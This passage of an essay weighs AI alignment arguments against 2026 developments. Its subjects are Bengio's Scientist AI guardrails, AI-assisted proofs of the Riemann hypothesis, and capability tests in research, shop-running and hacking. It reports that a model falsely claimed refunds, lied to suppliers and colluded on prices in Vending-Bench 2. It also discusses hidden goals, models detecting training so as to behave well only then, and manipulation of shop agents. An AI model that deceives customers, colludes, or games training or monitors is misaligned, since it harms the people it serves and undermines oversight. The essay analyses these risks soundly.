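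*Superintelligent Agents* also says that a Scientist AI could help to design experiments without being an agent. Yudkowsky had counted experiment design as a dangerous part of science because it already involves planning. With a Scientist AI, a separate program could choose the experiment for which the predictions of rival theories differ most. That program would still be planning, but its goal would be written in code that people can read.

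*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio hasn't explicitly defined the scope of the world model, so it may include people's social and mental lives. It would surely have to include them for the system to judge whether an action would harm people. The proposed Scientist AI would therefore be a very general system without agency, much closer to Ngo's hope than to a chess engine.

### The case that it will not develop goals

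In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and an Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor judges how likely each statement is.

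The central requirement is "consequence invariance", meaning that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens because of its answers. Developers can't keep the version whose forecasts turned out best after release, since that would favour a version that made its own forecasts come true. They can still record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a long scheme.

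Self-fulfilling predictions are a difficult case. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but if the AI predicts survival, the bank may well survive. Both predictions are accurate, so choosing between them means choosing what happens to the bank. The 2025 design avoids this by asking about an imaginary world in which the AI has no influence. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each announcement, and separate software picks an announcement using an explicit rule that people have checked, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm.

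Any action the system takes also goes through separate software that includes a guardrail. The guardrail compares the probability *p* of a specified harm with and without the system's answer. It converts each probability to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and blocks the answer if answering raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Doubling a very small risk raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

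Many small increases could still add up. If each of 1,000 answers adds only 0.01 to the natural log of the odds, and the increases accumulate, the total is 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who deploys the system would have to deal with this separately.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous despite the guardrail:

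chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

They group possible Predictors by score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those particular mistakes.

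One of their examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe damage to 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them, a total of 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

But a sceptic would deny that the mistakes are independent. Suppose that 1% of Predictors share a single flaw, such as underrating psychological harm, and that this flaw causes all 10,000 mistakes. Then the share of dangerous Predictors is 1%. A hidden goal would be this kind of common cause. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. It holds whatever the values of *R* and *C*, but nobody can compute either in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors could show that *R* is large,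 but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor with a hidden goal would either reveal it in the explanations or make a consistent pattern of errors about harm, and that training penalises such errors as long as it includes enough questions about safety. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden agents than ordinary training produces, but it isn't conclusive, because a goal might affect answers only in rare situations that the training questions didn't cover. They also accept that the Predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting them.

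### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports $30 million in funding and a staff of over a dozen researchers, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, puts the funding at $40 million.

Most of LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is theoretical. The 2026 safety argument lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no complete method for achieving it, and leaves testing the main assumptions to future work. LawZero's research page also lists a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the experiment, researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, and the models could easily identify that sentence. One of the two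 kinds of disturbance resembles a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to detect when it is in training, which could let it behave well only then.

LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and testing the core components at scale. At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems.

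LawZero hopes the finished system will, among other things, speed up AI safety research, which is also Ngo's favourite candidate for a pivotal task. People could ask a Scientist AI whether a proposed alignment method would work, and go through its reasons step by step. Yudkowsky's question about a restricted set of questions still applies, because nobody has shown that such answers would be enough.

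Like any oracle, the system could also become part of an agent if a user ran it in a loop and acted on its answers. The designers propose a guardrail to refuse dangerous requests, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. The 2026 argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, although LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says its researchers are now working on them.

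Even if the design is sound, it may not arrive in time. The companies ahead of LawZero are building agents, and they have far more money and computing power. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a Scientist AI less capable than the best agents could not reliably guard against them.

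## What kind of systems were first to solve hard intellectual problems?

In 2021 Ngo observed that AI had met several of its "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected. The algorithm that mastered chess, once seen as the pinnacle of human reasoning, is essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required a more flexible kind of learning, but the programs that beat the best players were nowhere near generalising to anything else. Ngo gave protein folding and the video games StarCraft and Dota as further examples. In the document he and Yudkowsky annotated that September, Ngo predicted that the trend would continue for theorem-proving, programming and much scientific research.

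Yudkowsky accepted the part about theorems, even the Riemann hypothesis. In his first conversation with Ngo, he had allowed that a shallow prover might manage one hard theorem. It would learn by practising against itself, and a wide memory and deep search would make up for its lack of understanding. Ngo answered that he was instead imagining a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, but perhaps understood only mathematics and at most a few sciences.

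The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November 2026. A version of Claude, Anthropic's general language model, did much of the work, rather than a specialist system, shallow or deep.

### Chess and proteins

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, fits Ngo's observation best. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips IBM designed for chess, and took a few minutes over each move. Hardly any of its skill came from learning. Grandmasters helped compile its library of openings, and its programmers adjusted the rules it used to evaluate positions.

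AlphaFold 2 learned much more for itself, but only about proteins. In 2020 it won a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, where 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with its relatives in other species and looks for mutations that tend to occur together. It uses these pairs to estimate which parts of the protein lie close together, because when two parts touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other so that they still fit. It then builds a three-dimensional structure and refines it by passing it back through the network several times, and the whole process takes minutes to hours.

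AlphaFold is better evidence for Ngo's view than any game-playing system, since biologists had wanted its answers for decades and it pursued no goals. But people had already done much of the work by stating the problem exactly and measuring about 170,000 protein structures for the network to learn from. A program also can't confirm AlphaFold's predictions by itself, because someone has to measure the protein.

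### From specialist provers to general models

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is fairly similar to Yudkowsky's shallow prover. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. A second language model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. It trained on every proof that passed the check, which prepared it for harder problems.

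At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. One solution took minutes and others up to three days, whereas the students get two sessions of four and a half hours. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof generated variations of it and trained on those until it could solve the original.

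A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. They read the problems and wrote their answers in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Specialised systems still did comparably well. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists a gold-medal result that summer for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover.

Olympiad problems have known answers, but by the end of 2025 both kinds of system were also solving open problems. Aristotle, working alone, proved a statement posed by Paul Erdős that had gone unproved for nearly 30 years, and wrote the proof directly in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, was impressed that nobody had intervened, but told people not to make too much of it. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克* (2025) reports that he thought the solution was relatively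 short and easy, and possibly already in the training data.

Around the same time, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human input. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* says he was surprised that the model used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry rather than the usual ones. One might expect this advantage from a system trained on a wide range of text.

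### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero lies on a single line. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*, and if the hypothesis holds, then for all but fairly small *x*,

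error in the estimate < √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. The formula is off by only 38,262, and under the hypothesis the error can't exceed about 1.1 million. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out far larger errors among numbers too big to check by counting.

Anthropic's first published attempt failed. In August 2026 an employee told an unreleased version of Claude to make a real effort to solve the problem, and it worked by itself for about a day and a half. According to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*, Claude divided the job among 60 sub-agents, which tried 650 ideas and wrote 31 million tokens. They raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. Claude also offered to write up the findings as a paper and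 recommended that a human number theorist check them.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of a three-and-a-half-hour run by one of the sub-agents, which sent 54 messages, used tools 53 times and never connected to the network. Another copy of Claude, not a person, had assigned it to develop one particular idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. The sub-agent found that the idea did not work, then turned the same mathematical object around and reached a different result by a route the assignment had not suggested.

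None of this seemed to bring the main problem closer to a solution. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

The successful attempt used a different approach and involved a person much more closely. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist on Anthropic's staff, had hoped to solve this problem since he was a student. He published a four-page note on 20 November, and thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes much of it. The note's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. It ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement.

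The proof descends from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used in a related setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, one builds a polynomial of degree *D* that vanishes at least *m* times over at each of its *N* solutions. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere can't have more than *D* zeros, even if repeated ones count separately. So

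*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D* ÷ *m*

For instance, if *D* is 1,200 and *m* is 10, there are at most 120 solutions. The difficulty is that people count how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point by differentiating it, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to a realistic setting that resembled it. There they considered chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would serve the same purpose as one repeated zero. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*. Alpöge expected that one line to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him in the last stages.

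Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since broken the core of the argument into 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the argument, which is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. These requirements conflict, much as a whole number divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 has to be zero.

### Who did what, and how anyone knows the proof is right

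Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean, in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean). Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints, explains that they checked four things:

1. The hypothesis as it stands in Mathlib is the real one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had gone over the wording carefully.
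2. Alpöge's code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Two of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also looked for hidden assumptions, since a proof that assumes its conclusion would still compile. He found only Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The fastest checker he used took just over three minutes.

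It's much harder to say how the proof came about. Alpöge chose the approach, and the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse (quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved*). But Alpöge admitted that parts of the proof use mathematics outside his field, which he doesn't yet fully understand. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and has not disclosed how many copies of the model ran, how much computing power they used or how long they worked between Alpöge's interventions.

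Many copies of Claude probably worked on the code in parallel, as they did in August. Even if Claude began writing it on 6 October and continued until the day of release, it produced nearly 400,000 lines a day, or between four and five every second. One copy could hardly keep that up while also finding the argument and correcting its mistakes.

Much of the code turned out to be unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines. They gave directions and suggestions, and Claude wrote all the code. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how Sernau expanded every definition until the proof was one flat chain, looked for shortcuts across it, and then packed it up again. Outsiders who had tried deleting unused code had removed only about 8%. They had also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the original. The rest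 was supporting material, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

### The other results of 2026

OpenAI published 706 significant results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Before then, sceptics could reasonably ask whether a single famous proof was a fluke, or whether AI was solving only famous problems that happened to suit it. OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. That problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI put the entire result into Lean.

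Three results from the weeks around the Riemann proof show how much the division of labour varies. On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. It also released a long-sought kind of fast algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimisation.

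The day before, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted an algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, and it makes no random choices, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three computer scientists as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their role was to verify, simplify and clarify its work.

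On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain objects in number theory. It used a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 and guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026).

| Result | Training: one domain or many? | Agent or team of agents? | How long? | What people contributed | Can a machine check it? |
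|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Deep Blue, 1997) | One, with little learning | A planner inside the game | Minutes per move | Openings and rules for valuing positions | Yes, by the rules of chess |
| Protein shapes (AlphaFold 2, 2020) | One | Neither | Minutes to hours per protein | The exact question and decades of measurements | No |
| Olympiad (AlphaProof, 2024) | One | A search inside formal proofs | Minutes to three days per problem | Translation of the problems into Lean | Yes |
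| Olympiad (general models, 2025) | Many | Largely undisclosed | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | The problems, and marking the answers | No, people marked them |
| More Riemann zeros on the line (Claude, August 2026) | Many | 60 sub-agents under a coordinating copy | About a day and a half | The request, and checks afterwards | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis (Claude and Alpöge, November 2026) | Many | Undisclosed, probably a large team | About six weeks | The choice of approach | Yes |
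| Navier–Stokes and the Hirsch conjecture (OpenAI, 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Cheapest network (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Many | Unclear | Unclear | Verifying, simplifying and clarifying | Three people checked it |
| A case of Cohen–Lenstra (Gemini 4, December 2026) | Many | A team of agents | Unclear | Guidance from Pagano | Yes, the main theorems |

Most of the gaps are in the columns about agents and time. Companies usually publish a theorem before they explain how their systems found it, so the table is better evidence about generality than about agency.

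### Have domain-bound systems lost their lead?

General models appear to have overtaken specialised systems at finding proofs. Specialised systems were ahead in 2024 and about level in 2025, and in 2026 general models produced most of the solutions to famous problems. Ngo's forecast was therefore half right. AI did become superhuman at some kinds of theorem-proving before anything like a takeover, but the systems that did so are far more general than the chess and Go programs he extrapolated from. They are closer to the broad AI scientist he described the following year.

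AlphaProof was already only partly narrow. It worked only on formal statements, but it contained a language model and depended on another one for its practice problems. So it was built from more than the rules of logic, unlike AlphaZero, which learned chess from just the rules of the game.

Broad knowledge of mathematics probably helped Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and the proof connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. But nothing in the proof suggests that Claude needed knowledge from outside mathematics, and a model trained on every mathematics paper and nothing else might have done as well.

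General models may have come first simply because companies spend most of their money on them. A company that wants one product for lawyers, programmers and scientists will train one large model, and that model will also be the best available at mathematics. So the fact that general models came first is good evidence of what people will build, but it doesn't show much about what the task requires.

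Domain-bound programs still have one important use, which is checking proofs. Lean's checker can only follow rules of inference, and people believe a 17-million-line proof only because the checker verified it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models, which are fuzzy and statistical, with the checker, which is hyper-literal. Using a simple, trusted program to check a powerful general system that people don't fully trust closely resembles Arbital's boxed theorem-prover, except that nobody kept Claude in a box or threw the proofs away.

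### Did the work need an agent?

A model is unlikely to get a proof of tens of thousands of lines right in a single answer. Something has to store the finished parts, pass on the checker's error messages and decide what to try next, so with present models the longest proofs seem to need an agent loop. GPT-5's solution of Schmitt's problem suggests that shorter proofs may not need one.

For work like shortening a proof, a large team of agents seems mostly to save time. While Anthropic was shortening the Riemann proof, a developer with the username jychang was doing the same with a single agent on a $100 ChatGPT subscription. He had got about 70% of the way, in 35,000 lines, when Anthropic finished. This is only one person's report, and shortening a proof is easier than finding one.

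These systems also showed only a limited kind of agency. Of the six factors on Ngo's list, the August sub-agent did well on planning and flexibility, since it dropped a failed idea and found a better use for the material. It did not need what he called scale, because nothing outside the mathematics affected its success.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to help. Nobody has reported Claude doing anything like this. The first AI able to do this task, one of Ngo's nine, was general and somewhat agentic, and it did mathematics when people asked it to. Ngo had said that the argument for pervasive goal-directedness probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and he seems to have been right. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because his AI was a superintelligence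 with no other goal, and Claude could find the proof with the computers it already had.

People also supplied some of the agency. Alpöge kept the project on one target for six weeks and decided which setting to work in. The August run had no such guide and reached a different target from the one it was set. We can't tell from one comparison whether the guide made the difference, because the later attempt also had much more time, a different approach and OpenAI's result to start from.

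Companies now train the models with so much reinforcement learning that we can't tell from the proofs of 2026 whether a model trained only to predict text would have found them.

### Why the next first may be different

Yudkowsky was calm about the theorem in 2021 but not about the announcement in 2026. He called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI, and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line might be able to make some that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. The two reactions are consistent because he is worried about what else the same training can produce, and was never worried about what a proof could do.

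Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The results so far fit both views. They have spread from number theory to geometry, fluid equations and the design of algorithms, but in all of these fields a program or a careful expert can tell whether an answer is right. The list of firsts is also biased toward such fields, because people notice a first only where success is unmistakable, and an AI's first real advance in political strategy might go unnoticed.

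A pivotal task might not come with a statement to prove. The verifiers could certify the Riemann proof within a day because experts had already agreed on exactly what it had to prove. Even so, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, warned that people must be careful that a Lean proof proves what they want. Alignment research has no vetted line of code that means "this system will do what its makers intend", and writing one would be a large part of the solution.

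Understanding has also come much more slowly than verification. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, accepted that the computer had approved the proof but did not yet understand it himself. Rubinstein wrote an explanation with the help of three AI systems, but its second version was still incomplete at 265 pages, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can wait, since the theorem is true whether or not anybody understands why. People deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI would be in a worse position if the only argument for its safety rested on a definition of "safe" that they couldn't judge.

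People may have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If the proof holds up, one person was about to reach the same result as the AI anyway. Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal tasks concerns things that people can't do by themselves, which might require rather different abilities.

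Forecasts also don't help much with the timing. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus predicted a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the proof they still predicted 2035. Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days before Alpöge's announcement. People who could be wrong by decades about a problem with an exact statement and 167 years of history are unlikely to know when an AI will first be able to do a task that nobody has yet managed to specify.

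## Are today's systems weaker at acting in the world than at research?

Ngo hoped that AI would become good enough at research to perform a pivotal task while it was still bad at takeover-type tasks. The 2026 proofs are encouraging evidence of research ability, but only in mathematics, and they are not evidence about takeover ability. Researchers have also tested models on software, alignment research, running shops, breaking into computer networks and changing people's minds. The models' abilities are very uneven, but not quite in the way Ngo expected.

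### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has the models attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In effect, the curve is

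odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, but only 20% of those that take 108 hours. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task in much less time.

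In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and according to METR (2026), the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is between three and four working days, close to the few days that Ngo had imagined an AI scientist staying on track. If the trend continued, models would reach 1,000 hours, or six months of work, in about a year and a half.

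This is strong evidence about bounded software work but much weaker evidence about takeover. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks were easier than real ones. A program scored every task, no task involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few punished mistakes. A takeover would differ on all four points. There would be opponents, computers and money would be scarce, and one mistake that people noticed could end the attempt.

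Real research is harder than the tests too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports how often agents completed research tasks inside the company by themselves. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's formula, these figures give a horizon of about two hours in October, up from a little under one hour in March. This rough calculation suggests that the horizon on real work is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

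Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data like these, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He has a good point about the forecasts, but the two sets of tasks are different, and both depend on estimates of how long a person would take, so the tenfold difference may partly come from the measurements.

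An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to a researcher, who can throw away the failures and choose which tasks to delegate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to tell exactly how much.

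### How good is AI at alignment research?

Alignment research matters more here than software does, because it was Ngo's candidate for a pivotal task. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a clearly defined part of that research. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An agent proposed training methods and data, tried them on a small open model, checked the scores and tried again. It had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

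The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, where

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the humans'. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could test many ideas and keep the best, while the human figure is for an average idea. But the result still matters, because testing many ideas quickly is one of the main advantages of an AI researcher.

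The agents might only have found ways to score well on those particular benchmarks, so the researchers also tested the agents' methods on benchmarks they had withheld and with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations in which somebody tries to make a model misbehave. The best methods worked on both, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is reassuring, but the original models were small, so even the larger ones were far from the most capable systems. The failures were also ones people already knew how to measure, and a powerful AI that hid its goals might not reveal those goals on any benchmark.

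This kind of work is also cheap. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had nine agents look for ways to train a model without giving it the correct answers. After a combined 800 hours of research, which cost about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97% of the improvement that correct answers would have brought.

In both experiments, people had chosen the problem and the measure of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models can judge which problems are worth working on. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and the model has to pick the one that experienced safety researchers prefer. Anthropic says researchers often disagree about such choices, so the benchmark concentrates on pairs where they agree. The best model chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher and 50% for guessing.

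Luck may explain much of the model's lead over guessing. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would do as well about one time in 25, and this model was the best of several.

TASTE's answer key records what researchers preferred after a fairly quick look. Nobody carried out both projects in each pair to see which taught them more, so a model could lose marks for being right. However, METR found a similar weakness in models on other tasks. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged that none of the designs was clearly useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of alignment research consists of tasks like these.

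Bad judgement could do more harm than slow progress. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan in which agents build the case that each new generation of AI is safe, and gradually take over the research as they improve. It argues that this could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. People can check whether a deception score has fallen, but they may not notice that an argument for safety has left out the most important danger. If the agents don't notice either, everyone involved could honestly believe a dangerous system was safe.

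### Running a shop

Running a small shop is a modest test of acting in the world, because the owner has to gain resources, deal with people who want different things, and keep going for months. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and talked to customers, while people did the physical work.

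Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude lost money running a shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and at one point promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let people talk it into repeated discounts.

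A second phase went better. By December 2025, newer versions of Claude had tools for tracking stock and customers, a second AI served as chief executive, and weeks with a loss had become rare. But people could still manipulate the AIs. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar shop in its newsroom, journalists used arguments and forged company documents to get almost everything for free, including a PlayStation. An AI so easily manipulated would have a hard time holding on to power.

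Simulations allow a closer comparison, because every model faces the same market. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But its worst run ended below $500, and every model had runs that went wrong. Some misread delivery dates or forgot their orders, and in one run Claude reported the daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so forgetting doesn't fully explain them.

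Andon Labs' harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year with suppliers who may overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with an average of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, about eight times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 made. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told customers that it had refunded them, lied to suppliers and, in a version with rival shops, agreed with its rivals to keep prices high.

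These results support Ngo less than they first appear to. Models that could write excellent software ran shops poorly, but the tasks differ in length as well as in kind. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop, the best time horizon on software tasks was about an hour, so it would probably have failed at a month-long research project too. A fair test would compare research and business tasks that take a skilled person equally long. These models are also much older than the ones in METR's November report, and the best score in the simulation rose by nearly half in three months, so today's models may be considerably better at running a shop.

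### Breaking in and persuading people

Hacking is more directly useful for a takeover than selling drinks, and models have become very good at it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says security reviewers had examined the network's design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

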